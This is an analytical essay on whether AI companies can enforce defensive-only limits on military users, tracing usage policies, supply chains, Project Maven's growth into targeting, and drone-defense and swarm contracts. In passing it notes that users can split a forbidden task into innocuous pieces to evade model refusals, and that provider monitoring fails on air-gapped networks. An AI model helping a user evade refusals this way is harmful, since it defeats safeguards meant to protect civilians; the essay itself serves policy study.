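# Can an AI Provider Enforce a Defensive-Only Limit on Military Customers?

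## What a defensive-only limit is and how a provider could enforce it

A defensive-only limit is a supplier's rule that its customers may use a product to protect people, systems or territory but not to attack. Some AI companies have supplied models to armed forces and defense contractors on that understanding, mostly for guarding computer networks and stopping hostile drones. The same customers also plan and carry out attacks, and a model that summarizes sensor data for an air-defense crew can do the same for a bomber crew. Whether the rule has any effect therefore depends on how well the supplier can detect and act on violations once the customer has the model.

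OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced this problem in December 2024, when it announced a partnership with Anduril, an American manufacturer of drones and anti-drone systems. The two companies planned to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's records of drone threats. Quartz reported that the models would then condense urgent data, reduce human operators' workload and improve their awareness of the situation. Some OpenAI employees asked how the company would prevent the technology from being used against crewed aircraft. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism*, managers replied that the collaboration covered only defensive systems. Anduril was also developing autonomous drones that can kill.

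Suppose a contractor in Anduril's position has such a product working, and a year later its military customer wants the same model in a system that finds ground targets for air strikes. The contractor might ask the provider (the company that makes the model) for permission, or it might change some of its own software without asking. The model itself may not need to change, because condensing data and reducing operators' workload are as useful in strike planning as in drone defense.

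### Limits by field, by function and by decision

Arguments about such cases often run together three different kinds of limit.

A field limit allows or prohibits whole areas of work, such as allowing cyber defense but not weapons. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the public rules for its Claude models, includes a limit of this type against developing or designing weapons. A field limit is easy to apply at signing, when the customer has to describe its project, but gets harder to apply as the project changes. It also restricts the work rather than the customer's industry. Anthropic states that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such, so a missile manufacturer could presumably use Claude for its payroll.

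A function limit restricts what the model does inside a larger system. For example, the model may detect threats and warn about them, but may not help aim weapons. Anthropic's weapons rule also includes a function limit, since it covers software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement". Read literally, this is stricter than a defensive-only limit, because it also covers targeting software for a gun that shoots down drones.

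A decision limit allows use in any field and for any function, but restricts who makes the decisions. In its July 2026 principles for national security work, OpenAI refuses to support systems that pick and engage targets without "appropriate levels of human authorization". It adds that people need not approve every action if they have made informed decisions about the type of target, the area, the duration and the other constraints. The US Department of Defense has a similar rule in Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. For that reason, *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies* described Anthropic's position on such weapons as the status quo in American policy. Shoker, who wrote the paper, led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years.

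The company "red lines" that made news in 2026 are either decision limits or limits on surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive named two uses the company would not accept: mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. He also called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defense of democracy and listed operational planning and cyber operations among the military's existing uses of Claude. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets the same two limits and adds a third on high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" systems.

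These published lines are much narrower than a defensive-only rule. An officer who uses either company's model to plan a bombing raid and personally approves every target crosses none of them. A gun that fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a human is purely defensive, yet Amodei's line would exclude it if Claude selected and engaged the targets.

### Why "defensive" is hard to pin down

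Military planners distinguish levels of action, and an operation can be defensive at one level and offensive at another. A country under invasion is strategically on the defensive, but when it bombs the airfield from which the invader's planes take off, it carries out a tactical attack for a defensive purpose. In *On War* (1832), the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz explained that an army can fight offensively within a defensive campaign, and he described defense as "a shield formed of blows delivered with skill" (Bibliomania, *Offence and Defence*).

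Drone defense shows how gradually defense becomes offense. A unit can shoot down the drone, jam its radio link, strike the crew that launched it, or bomb the factory that built it. Each step protects somebody, but each is further than the last from what most people would mean by protection. OpenAI said it rejected a categorical line between offense and defense because the distinction depends on purpose and context.

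A provider cannot use the law of war's definition of "attack" to separate offensive from defensive uses, because the definition covers both. Article 49 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, counts every act of violence against the adversary as an attack, "whether in offence or in defence". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds in its casebook that the territory makes no difference, so an army firing on its own soil is also attacking. The definition is broad because civilians need protection from whichever side is shooting, and much of that protection, including the duties of proportionality and precaution, applies specifically to "attacks", as CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* explains. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in its 2001 Kordić and Čerkez judgment, in a passage that the Case Matrix Network reproduces, that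 who used force first is irrelevant to whether an unlawful attack on civilians took place.

This definition does not settle every use of "attack". The Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an "Attack" under the Law of Armed Conflict* argues that the word should also cover seizure and theft where the law gives hospitals and cultural property special protection.

A separate body of law governs when a state may go to war. Under that law, the United Nations Charter gives a state the right to defend itself against an "armed attack." So a contract that says only "no attacks" has two legal readings, and neither helps the supplier. A customer that fires on an enemy aircraft over its own capital breaks the contract under Article 49. Under the Charter, the customer can bomb another country without breaking it as long as its government claims self-defense, which governments at war nearly always do.

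A supplier can tie the limit to a fact instead of a purpose. Anthropic's rule on hacking, for example, allows security testing on systems that the user owns or has the owner's permission to test, and forbids finding or exploiting weaknesses in other systems. An outsider can at least try to check who owns a server. A similar rule for drone defense might allow tracking unmanned aircraft within a set distance of a named base. Such rules only roughly match the idea of defense, so they will sometimes forbid uses that the supplier would not mind.

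### Who holds a contract with whom

Up to two other companies may stand between the provider and the military unit that uses its model. A cloud host, such as Microsoft or Amazon, owns the computers that run the model. An integrator, such as Palantir or Anduril, builds the model into its own product and sells it to the military. Each company has its own contracts, which do not have to include the provider's limits.

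The simplest arrangement is a direct contract, in which the provider can negotiate limits with the customer whose conduct it wants to restrict. In July 2025, for example, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million each (CDAO, 2025).

When the military buys a model through a cloud host, the model's provider may have no say in how it is used. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, worth up to $9 billion according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), is with Google, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. In 2023, OpenAI still prohibited all military use of its models, but former and current employees have said that the Pentagon used them through Microsoft's Azure service. Microsoft had a license to OpenAI's technology, and OpenAI's policies did not apply to Azure customers (TechRadar,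 *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*), so the ban failed without anyone breaking a contract.

When a military gets an AI model through an integrator, the terms that matter may be in a commercial agreement that the military never signed. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) gives the example of Claude. Anthropic had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, but Claude also reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to view a battlefield and choose targets. Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, warns that in such an arrangement the direct agreement may not fully determine what happens in the field.

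The integrator also decides what system the model becomes part of. In a Pentagon drone-swarm contest, a team led by the software company Applied Intuition planned to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into digital instructions. OpenAI said this was consistent with its usage policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. Shoker objects that compliance depends on whether one considers the translation tool alone or the weapon it helps operate. That seems right, and every function limit has this weakness, because a function looks more innocent when the supplier examines a smaller part of the system.

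### Contract terms, refusals, monitoring and withdrawal

A provider has four means of enforcing a limit, and they fail in different circumstances.

Providers usually start with contract terms. They commonly add a separate usage policy because, as TechTarget's *Business vs. provider* points out, they can change a policy on their own, while a new contract term needs the customer's consent. The latest revision of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. As written, the policy covers people who get Claude through cloud hosts and resellers, as well as the end users of other firms' products. But Anthropic reserves the right to agree on different restrictions with government customers, so outsiders cannot tell from the public text what an army may do.

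Contract terms are also hard to enforce against a government. Tillipman explains that under ordinary US procurement rules, a contractor in a dispute generally has to keep performing and seek relief afterwards, usually in money. Many of the AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside those rules and give the provider only the remedies it negotiated. In either case, relief tends to come months or years after the contested use.

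A provider can also train the model to refuse forbidden tasks. These refusals remain part of the model even on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet and so none to the provider. But the model can judge a request only from the request itself and its immediate context. A request to count the trucks in a photograph, for example, could come from a convoy's guards or from a crew about to bomb the convoy. A user can also split a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless.

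Customers can also bargain over refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected the wording and that the signed contract does not contain it. A government lawyer confirmed to reporters that the document was the signed version, then told them hours later to disregard the confirmation. Whichever account is correct, the Pentagon saw refusals as a restriction and tried to have them reduced.

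While the model runs, the provider can log requests and pass them through classifiers, programs that flag requests that seem to break a rule so that staff can review them. Logs can reveal a pattern across thousands of requests, such as a drone-defense account that has begun asking about trucks and buildings, whereas a refusal has to be decided on one request at a time. Monitoring requires access to the requests or logs. OpenAI argues that its Pentagon agreement is enforceable because the model runs only in the cloud, where the company operates and updates its own classifiers. On an air-gapped network, the customer can keep logs, but the provider can read them only if the customer hands them over. OpenAI accepts in its principles that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited".

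As a last resort, the provider can withdraw access. A provider that hosts the model can slow, suspend or close an account within minutes, but one whose model runs on the customer's own machines may have little to withhold except updates and support. Withdrawal also stops the permitted uses along with the forbidden one, and by then the forbidden use has already happened. A government may not allow it either. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic had ordered the military to stop using Claude, the US administration would have used government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The military's dependence on a model can last for months. In October 2026, eight months after the government had blacklisted Anthropic, Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement.

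The four can also conflict with each other. The Pentagon now asks its AI suppliers to permit "any lawful use". If a contract permits this but the provider's classifier blocks a lawful strike request, it is uncertain, as Tillipman notes, which one prevails.

### Three questions for any case

Whether an AI provider can enforce a defensive-only limit depends on the answers to three questions. The same questions apply to satellite companies and chemical exporters.

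A limit is easier to enforce if the supplier states it in terms that someone can observe. "For defensive purposes" doesn't meet that standard, because the purpose is in the customer's plans and the supplier relies on the customer to describe it. "Unmanned aircraft only" is better, because if the contractor in the drone example starts sending pictures of trucks, anyone who can see the pictures can notice the change.

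Whether the provider can see a breach depends less on the limit's wording than on the provider's place in the supply chain and where the model runs. If the contractor sends every request to the provider's own servers, the provider may well notice the trucks. If the contractor runs the model on a classified network, the provider may first learn of the strike system from news reports.

Enforcement depends on whether the provider can stop a breach and is willing to accept the consequences, which include losing the contract, whatever the government does in return, and losing business to competitors. Tillipman quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling employees in March 2026 that he expected at least one rival, presumably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A provider that cuts off the drone-defense contractor may therefore keep its own model out of the strike system,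 but the system may still be built with a competitor's model.

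## Project Maven: from labeling drone video to selecting targets

Project Maven is a Pentagon program that began in 2017 with software for labeling objects in drone video. Google supplied part of the software, said publicly that it was only for non-offensive uses, and left in 2019 after its staff protested. Other companies continued the work, and in 2026 the US military used the resulting system to help choose targets in Iran.

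### The labeling project and Google's assurance

Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work founded Project Maven on April 26, 2017, in a memo titled *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*. Military drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work wanted software that would find and classify objects in the footage and alert analysts to them, at first for the campaign against the Islamic State. He put the under secretary of defense for intelligence in charge, set up a steering group with members from the armed services and the Pentagon's legal office, and asked for monthly updates.

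Early accounts presented Maven as a help for overworked analysts. "This is not SkyNet," Breaking Defense (2017) wrote, referring to the hostile computer network in the *Terminator* films. At a technology conference that summer, Colonel Drew Cukor, the Marine intelligence officer who ran the project day to day, said the software would look for 38 classes of objects and might let one analyst do the work of two or three (Department of Defense, *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*). He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". But he also said that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects", which seems to describe more than an aid for analysts.

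Much of the inside story comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), for which Cukor talked to her every Friday for a year. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and reports that special operators in Somalia found the first version useless and disconnected it. They started using it again with a contractor's help. In one raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom every human observer had missed, but more than half of its detections were still wrong.

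Google joined Project Maven in late 2017. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron) revealed the company's role in March 2018. Google replied that it was supplying tools from TensorFlow, its open-source machine-learning library, for recognizing objects in unclassified data. Its spokesperson said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only".

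That sentence describes both what the software did and what it was for. Anyone who looked at the software could confirm that it flagged images, but whether the use was offensive depended on what the Pentagon did after a person had reviewed them. Google was badly placed to find out. Conger and Cameron noted that Google, unlike Amazon and Microsoft, did not yet offer a cloud service that could hold secret data.

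A raid in October 2019 shows that software that only flags objects for human review can still contribute to a lethal attack. US special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes how Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and how the ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopter fire killed two men and tore an arm off a third, who said that they were farm laborers driving home. The US military rejected his claim. Google's contract had ended seven months earlier, and it is unclear whose algorithm found the vehicle, but the software flagged something and a human decided what to do about it, as Google had described in 2018.

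### The protest, the exit and the principles

Google's managers tried to calm their staff by listing what the technology would not do. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, said it would not "operate or fly drones" (BGR). By April 2018 more than 3,000 employees had signed a letter of protest to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Fortune (2018)). The letter described Maven as a surveillance engine that detects vehicles, tracks their movements and gives the results to the Department of Defense (reprinted in IT-Online (2018)). The signers wanted Google to cancel the contract and adopt and enforce a rule that neither it nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology". In the terms used earlier, the staff wanted a field limit, while management was offering a function limit.

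On June 1, 2018, after several employees resigned, Google said it would let the contract lapse in March 2019. Managers had told employees that the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaks showed that executives hoped for $250 million a year and a way into other defense contracts, according to The Intercept (2019).

The same month, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to build weapons, or any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or to "directly facilitate" injuring them. It would continue to work with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue. The staff had asked for much stricter limits. The words "principal" and "directly" could allow a tool that labels trucks, because injuring people is not its main purpose and it does not fire the missile.

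Google kept renting computers to Maven under the principles it had adopted in response to the Maven protest. In early 2019 Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff by email that another technology company was taking over the Maven work and would run some of it on Google's cloud. Google would provide basic computing but none of its AI services. Walker wrote that the company's internal ethics review had approved the new vendor.

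Kraus reports that the Maven team also kept Google's algorithms after the contract ended and had a different company maintain them. Early in 2020 Apple bought that company and stopped its Maven work. Apple therefore did withdraw a service from Maven, but it had taken on that work only incidentally, through the acquisition, and by then the Pentagon had other vendors.

In February 2025, less than seven years after making the weapons pledge, Google removed the passage headed "AI applications we will not pursue" from its principles (The Boston Globe's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*). Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, defended the revision in a blog post on February 4. Computer Weekly quotes their argument that there was a global competition for AI leadership, that democracies should lead it, and that like-minded companies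 and governments should together build AI that "supports national security". Google could drop the pledge on its own because it was only a company policy.

### Palantir and the Maven Smart System

Cukor had wanted more from Google than labels. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Manson describes Cukor's aim as "a kind of Google Earth for war", a map on which AI would place the coordinates of whatever it found, along with other intelligence. When Google decided to leave, Cukor called Palantir, whose data platform he had used in Afghanistan. Palantir held out for a larger role than it was first offered, wanting to do the data analysis as well as build the display. Its pilot version became the Maven Smart System.

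By the end of 2018, the military was using Maven's algorithms at more than 60 sites, on text, photographs and security-camera feeds as well as drone video. In 2020, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing the Smart System directly for targeting, and the project began training models on satellite images.

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used Maven in a real war. By May it was sending the Ukrainians packages with the elevation, time and approximate location of things they might want to strike. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day. Kraus explains that the Americans called these packages "points of interest" to avoid suggesting that the United States was itself fighting Russia. The term shows how a customer can describe targeting in language that sounds like intelligence work.

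Toh and Ayoub report that the system now also draws on cell phone locations, social media and infrared sensors that work through cloud and darkness. The military has used Maven's tools to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen as well as Ukraine. Maven began as a pilot and is now a "program of record", a long-term program with its own line in the defense budget. The Pentagon plans to raise spending on the Smart System to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029, almost three times what it budgeted in 2024. The demonstration that won Work over in 2017 cost $120,000. By 2026 every US combatant command was using the system, and NATO had bought its own version.

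### The war on Iran and the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described the process at a Palantir conference in March, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) summarizes his account. The system combines radar signals, satellite and drone pictures, and intercepted communications into one view of the battlefield. It finds the friendly unit best placed to hit a given target and proposes how to attack and with what munitions. A commander can then choose a target and a strike package by clicking on a screen. Palantir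 has reportedly built Anthropic's Claude into the system, which commanders can also use to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance.

Planners used the system to attack, but the strike totals do not show how many of these targets AI found. Manson points out that a thousand strikes in a day need not be due to AI. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the military uses AI mostly for unknown or moving targets, and that human analysts have spent decades compiling lists of fixed sites in Iran.

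On the first day, a US missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Egypt Independent. A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the school site.

Reports agree that the intelligence on the site was out of date. The school had once been part of a military base, and US records did not show that it had become civilian. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, adds that investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier but the analyst's note was missed, and that computer systems did not exchange data.

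Accounts differ on AI's role. Albergotti's sources, including former military officials, blame the people who compile and check target lists. He argues that AI would probably have caught the mistake, since even a web search could have revealed the school. Officials also told *The New York Times* in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But Klare writes that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, concluded in a preliminary assessment that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. O'Connor cites reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

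These accounts may be partly compatible, because software that works from a wrong record will pass the error on faster. The Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing its findings, which investigators sent to Central Command in April, but it had not done so by November 26. If the military takes this long to explain one strike that has drawn worldwide attention, a supplier with no access to the classified network has little chance of checking thousands of ordinary ones.

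### Five extensions, each of them small

When a truck appears in a drone's video, the 2017 software labels it as a truck. Tracking shows where it goes next, and Conger and Cameron reported in March 2018 that Maven could already follow people as they came and went. Fusion puts the truck on a map with radar and radio signals, so an officer can see that it has stopped beside a missile battery. The software can then nominate the truck as a possible target, rank it against others, and pair it with an aircraft and a bomb.

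At each of these steps, the software takes over a task that military staff already did by hand, and a person still approves the strike. Google's phrase about flagging images for human review stays nearly true through to the strike. A limit on function gave so little protection here because nobody ever had to ask for permission to turn a labeling tool into a weapon.

The human share of the work shrank. The Smart System's developers counted six points at which a person took part in a cycle that can end in a lethal strike. Manson found in 2023 and 2024 that computers were replacing the person at three of these points and that the human role at another was becoming supervisory. A commander still made the final decision. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who expanded the Ukraine work as commander of the 18th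 Airborne Corps, later agreed that Maven was a weapons system.

Work approved the labeling. His memo also covered similar technology for other kinds of intelligence, so tracking and satellite imagery arguably needed no new mandate. Cukor pushed the fusion platform through. According to Manson, he would not break the law but was less concerned about breaking policy. The 18th Airborne Corps began using the system for targeting. It is unclear who approved its use for ranking targets and pairing them with weapons, partly because the Pentagon has for years exempted Maven from reporters' freedom-of-information requests.

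No supplier appears to have been able to veto Maven's expansion from labeling video to selecting targets. Google could decline to renew its contract, and Apple could shut down a team it had bought, but Microsoft and Amazon were, in Kraus's words, happy to take Google's place, and Palantir wanted the work to grow. A supplier also couldn't expect to know when the system was being used for more than before. Manson concluded from her reporting that no company can see everything the military does with its tools in a classified setting.

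### Drift or plan?

Critics of surveillance and military technology often describe such histories as function creep, the gradual expansion of a system's use beyond its approved purpose. An earlier example is the Predator drone, which the US Air Force bought for surveillance and flew unarmed over the Balkans in the 1990s. In 1999 engineers gave it a laser that could mark targets for other aircraft. In February 2001 the Air Force test-fired Hellfire missiles from a Predator, and by October armed Predators were in combat over Afghanistan.

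Maven looks similar from outside, and there is good evidence that nobody had planned its development. The early software was too poor to select targets. Palantir came in only because Google left, and the invasion of Ukraine gave the system a use that its founders could not have planned. Support came late even inside the Pentagon. A sharp skeptic of Maven took over the agency that had absorbed much of the project in 2022, and needed a few years to support it. Informed outsiders also accepted the narrow description of Maven. In June 2018 Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the essence of Maven as processing drone imagery so that people could understand it, and stressed that drones spend most of their time just watching (CNAS (2018)).

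Manson argues that targeting was always the intention. Work told her that for him AI had always been about autonomy, and that one form of autonomy was a system that identifies targets and matches them with weapons. The project was also trying from the beginning to put AI on the drones themselves, and perhaps on missiles. When she asked an interviewee whether Maven was meant to support strikes, he said "yeah, of course", and explained that "the goal of the intel is to take out high-value targets" (TechYes).

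People who helped build a successful system have a motive to remember having planned it all along, and Kraus wonders whether Manson sometimes got a curated view. The documents from 2017 don't have that problem, and they partly support Manson's account. Work's memo aims to produce "actionable intelligence" quickly and makes spreading the technology a priority once the drone work succeeds, but it doesn't mention choosing targets or weapons. Cukor's remark about weapon systems goes a little further. Most likely, the leaders wanted AI for targeting from the start and worked out how to do it as they went. "Function creep" therefore describes how the project looked to Google's employees better than it describes what the Pentagon did.

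If a system's use drifts over time, the supplier has to keep watching it for years, which it mostly cannot do on classified networks. But if the customer already plans to expand that use, the supplier can ask before signing where the project is supposed to lead and write the answer into the contract. Google could have done this in 2017. Breaking Defense had put Work's memo online that April, months before Google's contract began.

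## OpenAI and military drones: where protection becomes targeting

Unlike Google's assurance about Maven, which concerned software that labeled pictures, OpenAI's assurance about Anduril concerned systems that disable or shoot down aircraft. OpenAI and Anduril announced their partnership on December 4, 2024. Until January of that year, OpenAI's usage policy had prohibited all "military and warfare" uses, as Fortune (2024) reported.

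### What became of the Anduril partnership

In their announcement, reproduced in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership*, the two companies said they wanted to help counter-drone systems "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time". According to Defense One's *Can OpenAI power military drone defenses?*, OpenAI's models would work inside Lattice, the Anduril software that connects sensors, drones and weapons, and would turn its data into something operators can use.

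Detecting and assessing a threat gives a crew information, but responding to the threat can mean destroying it. The partnership therefore involved force from the start, and a "defensive" limit had to mean allowing some uses of force and not others. The companies also set a limit by product, saying that OpenAI's technology would not go into Anduril's other weapons, according to Analytics Insight. Anduril at least could check that, since it knows which of its products contain the model. But the announcement listed "legacy manned platforms" as well as drones among the aerial threats, so the OpenAI employees who asked about crewed aircraft had good reason to ask.

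Lattice also does much more than stop drones. In the week of the announcement, the Pentagon gave Anduril $100 million to expand Lattice's data-sharing network and open it to every service and combatant command (Albon, 2024). A model that summarizes Lattice data for an air-defense crew would be close to much other data and to other weapons.

The public has learned little about the partnership since then. The companies did not disclose financial terms, and neither appears to have announced a finished product. The US Army chose Lattice for counter-drone operations in November 2025, after tests in which it intercepted live targets, but the reports collected in OECD's *US Army Selects Anduril's AI Lattice Platform for Autonomous Counter-Drone Operations* (2025) do not mention OpenAI. In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* named Anduril's drone defenses as a possible but unconfirmed use of OpenAI's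 models in the war on Iran, according to a summary on daily.dev. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the defensive limit has held, or whether a product it would apply to exists yet.

### The same six steps in drone defense and in a strike

The US military divides an attack on a target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. It first notices something (find), establishes what and where it is (fix), and follows it as it moves (track). It then decides whether to attack it and with what (target), carries out the attack (engage), and checks the result (assess).

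Drone defense goes through the same steps, usually much faster. Sacra's *Lattice shows software-controlled defense platforms* describes an Anduril system in which a tower spots something, the software classifies it, a drone inspects it, and another system can be assigned to intercept it. The table compares a system that guards a base against drones with one that plans strikes on vehicles.

| Step | Counter-drone system | Strike system | What the software does in both |
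|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Radar picks up a small object flying toward a base | A drone's camera picks up a vehicle on a road | Detects objects in sensor data |
| Fix | Radar, camera and radio signals together indicate a hostile quadcopter and give its position | Pictures and radio signals together indicate a rocket launcher and give its position | Classifies the object and merges reports of it |
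| Track | The system predicts when the drone will reach the base | The system predicts where the launcher will stop | Links sightings over time and projects a path |
| Target | The system ranks the incoming drones and proposes a jammer or an interceptor | The system ranks the vehicles and proposes an aircraft and a bomb | Ranks objects and matches them with available weapons |
| Engage | After approval, the interceptor receives the drone's position | After approval, the aircraft receives the launcher's position | Sends a task and coordinates to a weapon |
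| Assess | Radar shows whether the drone is still flying | New pictures show whether the launcher is burning | Compares sensor data from before and after |

A language model would probably be most useful around the "target" step, where an operator has more data than they can review in the time available. Given a list of tracked objects and a list of available weapons, the model would do the same work for defense as for attack. For a crew defending a base, it might write that two quadcopters are coming from the north, that the nearer one will arrive in 40 seconds, and that the second jammer is in range. For a strike planner, it might write that two launchers have left their depot, that the nearer one will reach a bridge in 40 minutes, and that the second aircraft is in range.

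The target, its location and the weapon's effect make one of these uses protective and the other an attack, and all three are facts outside the model. The crew jams the radio links of unmanned quadcopters approaching its own base. The planner targets launchers, which are vehicles with people in them and may be far behind the front, with bombs that kill whoever is nearby. Lattice or a similar system has to record all three facts to work, so the integrator and the military can look them up. The model's provider sees them only if the requests include them and pass through its servers.

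The two systems differ in some parts. Image-recognition software trained on pictures of drones will be bad at recognizing rocket launchers until someone retrains it. A strike also requires work that drone defense mostly does not, such as estimating how many civilians are near the target. These differences would slow down a contractor trying to convert one system into the other. They are smallest for a general language model, which is what OpenAI contributed, because its training covers trucks and bridges before any military customer trains it further.

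Sometimes a contractor would not have to convert a defensive system for targeting. Some drone detectors use the radio link to locate the pilot as well as the drone. A base commander can send guards to the pilot's position or give the same coordinates to an artillery unit.

### A contest to command drone swarms by voice

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a contest that led several AI companies to divide the work by component. The announcement, *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), offered up to $100 million for an "orchestrator", software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for a group of unmanned vehicles. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the military, ran the contest with the Navy and a new autonomous-warfare group under Special Operations Command. Michael Dodd, the unit's acting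 deputy director, said the orchestrator would "directly impact the lethality" of the vehicles, and nobody presented it as protective.

The contest has five phases, starting with software alone and ending with live demonstrations, according to DroneDJ (2026). The later phases cover "target-related awareness and sharing" and then "launch to termination". A company can join only before the first phase and must complete each phase to enter the next. An AI company that joined for the harmless first phase could read in advance what the last one would involve, whereas Google might have said in 2017 that it did not know what Maven would lead to.

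OpenAI joined a US drone swarm trial through Applied Intuition and a second defense contractor, whose bids the Pentagon selected. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken orders and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targeting. StartupTalky's *OpenAI Selected for Voice-Control Technology in US Drone Swarm Challenge* reports that OpenAI said it had made no bid of its own and that its part would be minimal.

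Anthropic bid for a larger part. *Anthropic made pitch in $100 million autonomous drone swarm contest* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by ThePrint, describes its proposal. Claude would translate a commander's intent and also coordinate the fleet, but would not choose targets or make decisions about weapons. Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon at the time over its refusal to support fully autonomous weapons, but it did not think the bid crossed that line, because a human could monitor the swarm and stop it. It also proposed joint research on developing and evaluating autonomous weapons safely. The Pentagon did not select the bid, and Bloomberg could not find out why. Anthropic's reasoning was consistent with its red line, but that line has little to do with a defensive-only limit, which would have ruled out a lethal swarm however closely a human watched it.

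Google won a place in the Pentagon's drone swarm contest, but on February 11, a few weeks after submitting its proposal, it told the government that it would not continue. Google officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records reviewed by Bloomberg show that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Some Google staff who had worked on the bid were disappointed. A spokesperson later said that Google had decided "not to pursue a bid", which is hard to reconcile with the proposal it had submitted.

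SpaceX and xAI, two Elon Musk companies that had just announced a merger, reportedly took on the whole project, and there is no report that they excluded any component. Musk had signed an open letter in 2015 warning against autonomous weapons. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* contrasts their entry with OpenAI's.

Of these companies, only Google chose to keep its technology out of the contest entirely, which it could do easily because it left before the military depended on its work. It gave a lack of resources as its reason, so it also avoided committing itself to refuse the next such project. In April 2026 it reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose", with no veto over operations. The contest continued without Google. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One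 Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the Pentagon announced on November 19 that the program had advanced and that it would publish the results at the end.

### Is a command translator outside the weapon?

OpenAI's position is easiest to defend for a command such as "left". The commander has made the decision, the model translates it into a form that a drone can process, and other software flies the drone. Radios carry orders to fire, but few people would say that radio manufacturers take part in targeting. There is also a safety argument for limiting the model to translation. Several defense officials told Bloomberg that the military should use generative AI only to translate commands, because they did not trust it to control what drones do.

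The contest involves more complex orders than "left", however. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm 'orchestrator'* (2026) quotes sample orders from the guidance for companies. One tells five craft to form a diagonal line. Another tells vehicles to hold their position and save battery power "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". The second order leaves some program to determine what counts as a threat, whether one has crossed the line, and what the vehicles should do next. If the language model makes these decisions, it is doing part of the "target" step. It may also have to make them without its operator, since enemy jamming can cut off contact, according to the guidance.

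The model's distance from the weapon therefore depends on how much it adds to the commander's words. The head of the autonomous-warfare group wants commanders to state effects, constraints, timing and priorities, and to leave the programming to the machine. The more freely they can speak, the more the orchestrator has to infer. A translation error can also change who dies even if the model selects no targets, for example if an officer orders the swarm to spare the second group of vehicles and the model writes "first".

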